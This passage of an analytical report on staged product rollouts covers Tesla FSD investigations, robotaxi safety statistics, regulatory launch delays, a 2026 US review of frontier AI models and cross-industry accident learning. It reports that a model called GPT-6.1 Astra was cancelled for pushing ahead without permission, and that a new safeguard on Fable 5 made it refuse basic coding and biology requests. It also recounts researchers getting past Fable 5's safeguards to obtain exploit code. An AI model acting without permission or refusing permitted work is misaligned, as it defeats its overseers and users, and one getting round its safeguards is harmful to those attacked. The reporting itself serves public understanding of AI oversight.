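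NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the pedestrian died in November 2023, and that Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improvement the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released it or to which cars.

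About 2.4 million cars had FSD when the investigation began. If the nine crashes were spread evenly among them, a group of 11,728 cars followed for the same length of time would have had about a 4 percent chance of even one crash. NHTSA thinks crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying them consistently.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the step before it can seek a recall. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the investigation now covers 3.2 million cars and six more crashes that may be related. That July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage with and without FSD, and for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

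NHTSA opened the second investigation in October 2025 to examine cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. EVMagz reported that the count had risen to 80 by December. NHTSA then gave Tesla more time to answer its questions, partly because Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to an exchange published by NHTSA (2026). The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted three simultaneous federal inquiries into FSD, including one into how Tesla reports crashes.

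Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there. A stage of a few thousand randomly chosen cars might not have included anyone who regularly drove through Joppa. Wide release exposed the fault because somebody drives through every intersection in the country, but it also meant that people in Joppa discovered the fault while driving in traffic.

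### How many miles would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars must travel to prove that they are safe. They started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with miles in place of people, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

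This is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If self-driving cars did kill 20 percent fewer people than human drivers do, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving it. Injuries and reported crashes need far fewer miles because they are more common than deaths. Showing that self-driving cars have no more injuries than human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing the same for reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without one.

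Tesla's robotaxis had driven about a million miles without observers by September 2026. Human drivers would have had about two reported crashes in that distance. Even if the robotaxis had had none, that would have been weak evidence that they were safer than human drivers, because equally safe cars would have no crashes 15 percent of the time. A million miles also provides almost no information about the risk of deaths.

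A larger fleet accumulates miles much faster. Suppose each car drives 20 miles a day with FSD:

| Cars | Time to drive 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| 824 | 46 years |
| 11,728 | 3.2 years |
| 53,822 | 8 months |
| 362,758 | 38 days |

The early stages of the rollout could not test FSD's risk of causing deaths, however careful Tesla was, because only a nearly full release could have produced enough miles to judge that risk within a reasonable time.

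The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini (2025) explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Tesla sometimes released several versions in a month. If Tesla counts only the current version's miles, it starts again from zero with every update, and if it counts the miles from all versions, it assumes that no update has made the car more dangerous, although the October 2021 update did.

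A reasonable compromise is to give miles driven on earlier versions some weight when a change is small and has passed simulations and track tests. But nobody has a reliable way to decide how much, and a small change to a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations its engineers never considered. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and recommend combining road tests with simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies.

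### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla's billions of miles of customer driving appear to solve this problem. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in cars using Autopilot, its name for its driver-assistance technology. It reported one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and gave an American average of one per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would make Autopilot about nine times as safe as the average driver.

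Much of the difference could come from the roads. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose cars crash once every four million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not the software is on. If 90 percent of the software's miles are on highways but only 30 percent of ordinary drivers' miles are, the software will average one crash every 3.1 million miles and the drivers one every 1.3 million. The software will look more than twice as safe even though it has no effect on crashes.

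The comparison group is also unsuitable. The national average includes older cars without automatic braking, and the people who drive them differ from Tesla drivers in age and income. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, whereas the national average is based on crashes reported to the police, most of which don't set off an airbag. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes some of these differences but not the difference in roads. In late 2025, Tesla began publishing separate figures for FSD, split between highways and other roads, which answers part of the objection.

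Supervision is harder to adjust for, because the figures describe a driver and the software working together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every thousand miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000, there will be one crash every million miles. Drivers who come to trust the software and correct only 995 will crash five times as often, although the software has not changed. A good record with supervision therefore shows little about how safely the car would drive without it. The record might not last, because the better the software gets, the less reason drivers have to pay attention.

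A fair test would compare the same drivers on the same roads with FSD randomly switched on or off. Tesla could run this test with a feature flag. The monthly mileage data that NHTSA requested would help less, but it would let the agency calculate incident rates instead of only counting incidents.

### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a taxi service with no human driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the same month Tesla released its beta. It then expanded one city at a time. In each, trained employees first drive the cars, then Waymo's staff ride without a driver, then invited passengers do, and finally anyone can. Waymo opened fully in San Francisco in June 2024 and Los Angeles that November, and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025.

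This approach lets Waymo measure safety better. Its cars have no driver to correct them, so every crash counts against the system, and Waymo can compare them with human drivers in the same cities. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own researchers did the study and the number of serious crashes was small, but the results are much stronger evidence than Tesla's figures.

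Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, less than half of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock give as the minimum for assessing deaths. It was adding about 30 million miles a quarter, and at that pace it would reach the minimum around the end of 2026. By then it would have changed both its software and its cars, so the miles would not all come from the same system.

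Expanding city by city doesn't reveal every fault early either. In December 2025, after five years of carrying passengers, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, including in Austin and Atlanta.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded faster. In August 2023, California let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise had several hundred cars and was starting service or tests in several other cities. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

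Cruise's crash happened in the city where it had the most experience, and the circumstances were so unusual that a slower expansion might not have revealed the fault any sooner. People often blame the company's rapid expansion, but that mattered more afterwards, when Cruise had to withdraw cars from several cities at once. Cruise also lost regulators' trust by failing to make clear that its car had dragged the woman. It later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

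*Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) explains that Tesla is still betting that software which learns from examples will let it expand to more cities faster than Waymo. Tesla may be right, but so far, having hundreds of thousands of customers test FSD has not got it to driverless service sooner than Waymo, which used a smaller fleet with trained drivers.

### People who never agreed to take part

Tesla's customers accept its conditions before they first use FSD, and in 2020 they paid $8,000 for the option, but nobody asks the people around them. In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies he had been using automated driving assistance. Another Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD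 was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) reports that Tesla has confirmed driver assistance was engaged. The victims had no say in the risk, though neither report proves that the software caused the crash.

Critics raised this problem in the beta's first week. KSL's *Tesla's release of new 'self-driving' software closely watched by U.S. regulator* quotes Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, as calling it dangerous to have untrained consumers test such software on public roads. The group's members included Waymo and other Tesla competitors, but its point about training was sound. Waymo's test drivers learn how the system fails and work in shifts, whereas Tesla's testers used the software while commuting.

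Tesla replies that delay also leads to deaths. Musk argued in 2016 that once assisted driving is safer than unassisted driving, it would be morally wrong to withhold it for fear of bad press or lawsuits. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) takes seriously the related argument that releasing cars before they are as good as human drivers might help them improve faster and save more lives overall. But early crashes could also cause a backlash that stops the industry.

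Early release can save more lives than it takes. Crashes killed about 32,000 Americans a year when Kalra and Paddock wrote. If a mature system prevented a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 3,200 more deaths, so testing that brought the system forward by a year could cause hundreds of deaths and still save lives overall. But this argument holds only if FSD with an ordinary driver is already safer than the driver alone, which Tesla's figures don't establish, or if testing by customers produces a safe system sooner than testing by professionals. Waymo's record is evidence against the second claim, at least for taxis in cities.

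Getting consent from every road user is impossible, and nobody agrees individually to share the road with learner drivers or new models of car. People accept these risks through governments, which license drivers, require insurance and can forbid what they consider too dangerous. In this sense, Waymo's and Cruise's driverless services in California had a form of public consent, because they needed state permits. FSD didn't need one because a driver was supervising it. Calling it a beta made no difference to other road users, and NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla in a letter that people were using the software on public roads.

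Governments could protect bystanders better without banning public tests. Kalra and Paddock propose pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability, so that an injured person would not have to prove whether the driver or the software was at fault. Publishing crash records would also help. Hill and Parkinson found three more deaths in federal filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026), but redactions limited what the public could learn about them. Companies can have good reasons to keep technical details from competitors, but withholding a description of the crash from people who share the road with the same software is much harder to justify.

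## Do delays caused by governments work as staged rollouts?

When a law delays a product in one region, people elsewhere use it first. This resembles a staged rollout by country, like Waymo's city-by-city expansion, but the delay is rarely meant to find faults. Governments can also ask a company to hold back a launch everywhere, as the US government did in June 2026.

### Europe's late arrivals

Two European Union laws have caused most of the well-known delays. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology companies to let competitors' products work with theirs.

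| Product | Reached the public elsewhere | Reached the region | Gap | Legal reason | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Blocked on 31 March 2023 | Restored on 28 April 2023 | 28 days | GDPR: use of personal data in training, no age check | Clearer privacy notice, a form to object to training, an age question |
| Google's Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | GDPR: the Irish regulator wanted an assessment of the risks to privacy | More information and controls for users |
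| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 days | GDPR: training on Europeans' public posts | Text chat only, from a model not trained on those posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | DMA, as Apple interpreted it | More languages, no summaries of news alerts |

The law doesn't account for the full length of these gaps. Meta hadn't planned to bring its assistant to the EU before the summer of 2024, when the Irish regulator asked it to wait. Apple Intelligence supported only English at first, and French was added worldwide on the day the product reached iPhones in the EU, so French speakers in Paris could use it in their language as soon as those in Montreal could. Apple also chose to delay its EU launch, which no regulator had forbidden, because it thought the DMA might force it to weaken its users' privacy and security.

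In June 2026, American export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 offline. The government let a group of US organisations use it again on 26 June, but Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access on 30 June.

### Could anyone learn from the gap?

A regional delay means that one population gets a product before another. This can improve safety only if somebody compares the two populations, the regions are similar enough for the comparison to be informative, and the late region gets a corrected product.

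The last condition is the easiest to meet. In December 2024, Apple's new feature for summarising notifications showed some iPhone owners a false story, attributed to the BBC, that the man accused of murdering a health-insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple switched off summaries of news alerts in January. When the feature reached iPhones in the EU at the end of March, it no longer summarised the news. Google's AI Overviews, which had displayed advice to put glue on pizza in May 2024, reached Germany, Italy, Spain and several other European countries in March 2025, long after Google had fixed the most notorious errors.

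Europeans benefited from the delay in both cases. But the faults were obvious enough that journalists and users noticed them within weeks, without needing to compare exposed and unexposed regions. Such a comparison would be more useful for harms that are common anyway, such as mental-health crises.

Such a comparison would be difficult. Suppose 3 percent of a country's people use a chatbot, and it doubles their risk of a crisis that normally affects one person in 10,000 each month. The national rate then rises by only 3 percent. Detecting this increase within a month would require about 177 million people in each region by the usual sample-size formula, three times the population of Italy. A year's delay would reduce the number to about 15 million, if nothing else caused the two regions' rates to diverge.

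Two regions nearly always differ in more than the date a product launched. Countries treat and record mental illness differently, and one may have a recession or a hard winter that the other doesn't. People in the late region have also usually had some exposure to chatbots. Europeans who were waiting for Bard or Meta AI, for example, could already use ChatGPT. Comparing the two regions can therefore show the effect of one company's product, but not the effect of chatbots in general unless all of them were delayed.

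### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that a recent fault had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could get unsuitable answers.

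Because OpenAI cut off all of Italy at short notice, economists could use the ban as a natural experiment, comparing Italians with people in countries that still had ChatGPT. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky did this first, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools that hide a person's location rose at the same time, so many Italians probably got around the block.

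In a later, larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same two economists followed over 36,000 GitHub users. They found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT. They also found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares of Italian companies with the most to gain from generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares of those with less to gain.

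All three studies measured economic gains and losses. They didn't look for changes in health, fraud or cheating at school, and a month would have been too short to detect most of these. The ban also removed a product people had been using for four months, which isn't the same as introducing it late. People who rely on a tool may struggle at first without it, even if they would have managed well had it never existed.

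The inquiry revealed more about safety than the gap in access did. When ChatGPT returned, Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The check was weak because a child could press the button too. But the Italian authority had identified the lack of protection for children more than two years before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. It found the problem by checking the product against a list of legal duties, much as NHTSA found Tesla's faults at stop signs. It could have done so without blocking ChatGPT, although OpenAI might have responded more slowly.

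### The companies' objection

Technology companies argue that these delays deprive people of useful products for no benefit. Meta called the Irish regulator's request a step backwards for European innovation. Apple wrote in 2025 that the DMA was making its European customers wait for new features and leaving them with a worse experience. OpenAI said its American delay kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

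The claim that the delays reveal little is mostly right. Nobody at Meta or the Irish regulator designed the 540-day gap to test safety, and it produced no findings about safety. The claim about the harm to users from waiting is more mixed. A person who wants help with a letter loses something by waiting, but can usually get that help from a competitor. The GDPR delays also protected people's control over their data, which is a separate benefit from safety and can't be measured by how many faults the delays exposed.

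The companies' explanations for the delays also deserve some caution. A company may blame the law when it isn't ready to launch in more than twenty languages or doesn't have enough chips to serve another continent.

### The executive order of 2 June

The American delays of 2026 were more directly about safety. Officials became alarmed in April, when Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' ability to attack computers to decide which ones are "covered".

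Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The government's access comes before the limited preview, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, though news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

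The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for AI models. Officials had 60 days to work out the details of the process, and two models arrived before they finished.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for its vetted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

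The government feared that hostile users would get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major supplier of computing power to Anthropic, had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

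Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including some from competitors. Several of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These models amount to the control group in a canary release, and by that standard Fable had done no worse than what was already on the market.

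Anthropic had an interest in that result, but independent experts came to the same conclusion. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and company leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who led the group, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). In SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, another executive said that such restrictions hold back defenders,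 who follow the rules, while attackers probably already have similar models.

The government had some reason to be cautious. Within days of launch, outsiders had found a gap in the safeguards of a model that Anthropic had described as very well protected, and finding one gap usually means there are more. An engineer with an unclear canary result also pauses the rollout, but the government's order took the model away even from people who already had it. An export control also suited the problem poorly, because a trick for getting past safeguards works just as well for American criminals as for foreign ones.

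The suspension lasted 19 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that some customers complained that the model had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension corrected fairly little.

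One useful result was a plan for deciding such cases in future. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, with four questions:

- How much does the technique add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could somebody discover it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first two. If governments accepted a scale like this before the next alarm, it would help them decide when to stop a release, as an agreed error threshold does for engineers.

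### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners instead. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A person familiar with the request told Axios that officials made it because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability and wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

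About 20 customers got access to the model on 26 June. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave its views on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI accepted this as the quickest route to a wide release but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

CAISI tested the model further during the 13-day preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman said the company made many changes during these talks but did not say what they were, as Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* The delay may have led OpenAI to correct something important. Without knowing what changed, outsiders can't tell whether the 20 customers, government testers or OpenAI itself found any faults, or whether other developers should look for them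 too.

Newspapers reported that the government had given OpenAI permission to release GPT 5.6, but a White House official objected that companies decide for themselves when to release a model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official was right that the order of 2 June doesn't require permission. But OpenAI received the government's request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and would have found it hard to refuse.

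### Has the review become regular?

The government finished its framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but then declined to publish it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed uncertainties about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

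Most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models whose abilities are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them, and employees' access is limited. If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, the review could interrupt the internal use from which OpenAI has learned most about its recent models.

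Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more relevant to what the public will get, since a model can change a great deal in the last weeks before release, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

A standing process exists, but outsiders can't see whether it works the same way for everyone. The launches since August show no clear pattern, and outsiders can't tell from the dates how long officials had each model beforehand. Altman had hoped for a process that was "understandable, fair and quick". The later previews were mostly quick, but because the process is secret, it is hard to understand and outsiders can't judge whether it is fair.

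*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he objects that a president could use secret rules to favour one company or political party over another. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also criticises the lack of consistent rules, and Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

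There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published ones and attackers could learn from them. These reasons don't apply to the length of each stage, the kind of result that would prolong it, or a summary of what the testers found.

### A stage designed for learning

Utah has taken a very different approach to AI that prescribes medicine. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

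| Patients | What a physician does | Upper limit on the error rate if the physician finds none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The limits, which come from the rule of three, are modest, but the regulator knows what they are. That isn't true of GPT-5.6's 13-day preview. A physician also reviews each of the first 500 decisions, so the count of mistakes doesn't depend on patients noticing and complaining. During the first 100, a bad prescription shouldn't reach any patient, but the state still learns that the AI would have made it.

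However, the pilot tracks harm to patients only indirectly, by measuring how often a physician disagrees with the AI. A physician can spot an unsuitable drug, but may not discover that a patient failed to mention a pregnancy, which rules out some acne creams. These treatments also often take two or three months to work, so if patients sign up quickly, the AI could reach its 500th prescription before anyone knows how well the first 100 worked. Requiring a minimum time as well as a minimum number of patients would solve this.

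The weekly sample will be a weaker check. If it contained 20 prescriptions and one in 100 were wrong, the physician would see an error only about once every five or six weeks. A fault introduced by a later software update could go unnoticed for a month or more, unless the AI went back to an earlier stage after each important update.

Utah can count patients this way because the task is narrow and a physician can recognise most wrong answers. A single expert who checked a general chatbot's first 500 conversations would learn little about the billions that follow. Regulators could still use the method for particular uses of a chatbot, such as advice about medicines, where a qualified person can recognise mistakes.

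## Do lessons from one company's rollout reach the others?

Most of what a company learns from a staged rollout stays inside the company. When a physician in Utah corrects one of Nolla's prescriptions, Nolla and the state learn about the fault, but other companies with the same fault may never hear of it. A company's engineers have the logs and canary results, and they know which faults they caught before anyone was harmed. Outsiders mostly see the failures that become public, and often only the symptoms. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals could read that the model pushed ahead without permission, but it would have helped them more to know which change in training had caused this.

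The safety learning curve gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy could raise accident rates. Suppose five equally large companies sell similar products, and b is again 0.3. A company that learns only from its own users has a fifth of the industry's experience, so its accident rate is 5^0.3, or about 1.6, times what it would be if all five pooled their lessons. A newcomer with 1 percent of the industry's use would have about four times as many accidents per use as it would with pooled lessons. The real increase is probably smaller, because some lessons apply to only one product and companies learn from rivals' public failures.

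### Why companies share too little

A company that publishes a detailed account of its mistake bears the cost alone, while its rivals get much of the benefit. Suppose the account would save each of four rivals $5 million and cost the company $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Publishing would leave the industry $18 million better off, but the company would lose money.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The fear of liability is reasonable, because the states suing OpenAI accuse it of misleading people about its safety testing, and a frank account of a missing test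 could become evidence in such a case.

A safety method can also be a commercial advantage. A developer whose classifier stops attackers without refusing harmless requests has a better product, and may not want to explain how the classifier works. Other lessons are dangerous to publish, since criminals could use a full description of a jailbreak to carry it out.

Companies are also unsure what the law allows, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law when he spoke to a congressional subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A Senate proposal would give companies a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic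 agree to collaborate on AI safety*). An exemption limited to those topics would not help a company that wanted to share findings about chatbots and delusions.

### What accident records show

Railroads provide some of the best evidence on whether organisations learn from one another's failures. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad learned mostly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to, but learned less from its own accidents and more from other railroads' when the rate was well above or below that level. Companies whose record is close to their target may therefore pay little attention to their rivals.

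*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that they did so through outside investigators' recommendations and new regulations. Similarly, *No Firm Is an Island* (Madsen and Desai, 2018) found in a worldwide sample from 1981 to 2011 that how quickly large airlines learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively industry-level bodies monitored them.

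The evidence from American airlines doesn't clearly show that companies learn from each other's accidents. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 airlines between 1983 and 1997 to find what reduced each airline's rate of events per 100,000 departures. As the whole industry accumulated miles, the rate fell at airlines with several types of aircraft, but not at those with only one or a few. The larger, more varied airlines may have had staff to study other companies' accidents, or regulators may have pressed them harder. But industry miles also increase with time, so the fall could equally reflect better aircraft and stricter rules.

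A clearer result was that airlines improved more when their past accidents had a variety of causes. One executive described two accidents within a year, one after a pilot took off without de-icing the plane and the other after a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. The airline found that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying because it put so much emphasis on leaving on time. Either accident alone would have looked like individual carelessness. This benefit came from airlines' own accidents and went mainly to those with simple fleets, but it suggests that a company could miss a shared cause if it sees only its own few failures.

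Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 attempts to launch rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, over 400 of which failed. According to passages quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), organisations learned from their own and others' failures, but the researchers found no significant learning from anyone's successes. Some of the improvement after an organisation's own failure could just be its luck returning to normal, but that wouldn't explain improvement after another organisation's failure.

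Organisations also remembered failures longer than successes. After one year, they kept 89 percent of what they learned from a failure and 34 percent of what they learned from a success, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. If they kept forgetting at the same rates, after three years they would have 70 percent of what they learned from the failure and 4 percent of what they learned from the success.

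Staged rollouts are meant to keep failures small, but the launch study suggests that organisations learn poorly from small failures. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. Foam also struck Columbia at its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) contrasts the response to Atlantis with the major investigation and 29 recommended changes that followed the loss of Columbia. A team that rolls back a bad canary release within an hour could easily investigate as little as NASA did after the Atlantis launch, and nobody outside the company would know that there was anything to investigate.

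### How aviation and nuclear power passed lessons on

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the pilots at TWA.

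The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts can call the person who sent a report to ask for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person, warn whoever can fix the problem and add many of the reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

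Some research supports this leniency. Haunschild and Sullivan cite a study that found private pilots learned more from accidents than commercial pilots did, and attributed the difference to commercial pilots having to answer to supervisors. Because pilots choose whether to send reports, the reports can show that a runway sign confuses people but not how often.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA and the airlines, investigates accidents. It can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings and recommends changes to everyone concerned. It can't order anyone to make those changes, because that power belongs to the FAA. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on causes.

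Without an order, a company may ignore even a good recommendation. Haunschild and Sullivan describe how British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector, a part of Concorde's landing gear, in 1995. Although British Airways and Air France were the only airlines that flew Concorde, investigators of Air France's Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France still hadn't made the changes. The changes might not have prevented the crash, which the investigators blamed mainly on a burst tyre.

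The nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. An engineer at the company that had built it urged colleagues to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, the operators there made much the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

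That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants, and circulates lessons from faults anywhere in the industry. It also grades the plants and shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at private meetings. The plants' insurer takes the grades into account. The public doesn't see the inspection reports, which encourages candour among the companies but prevents outsiders from judging how strict the inspectors are.

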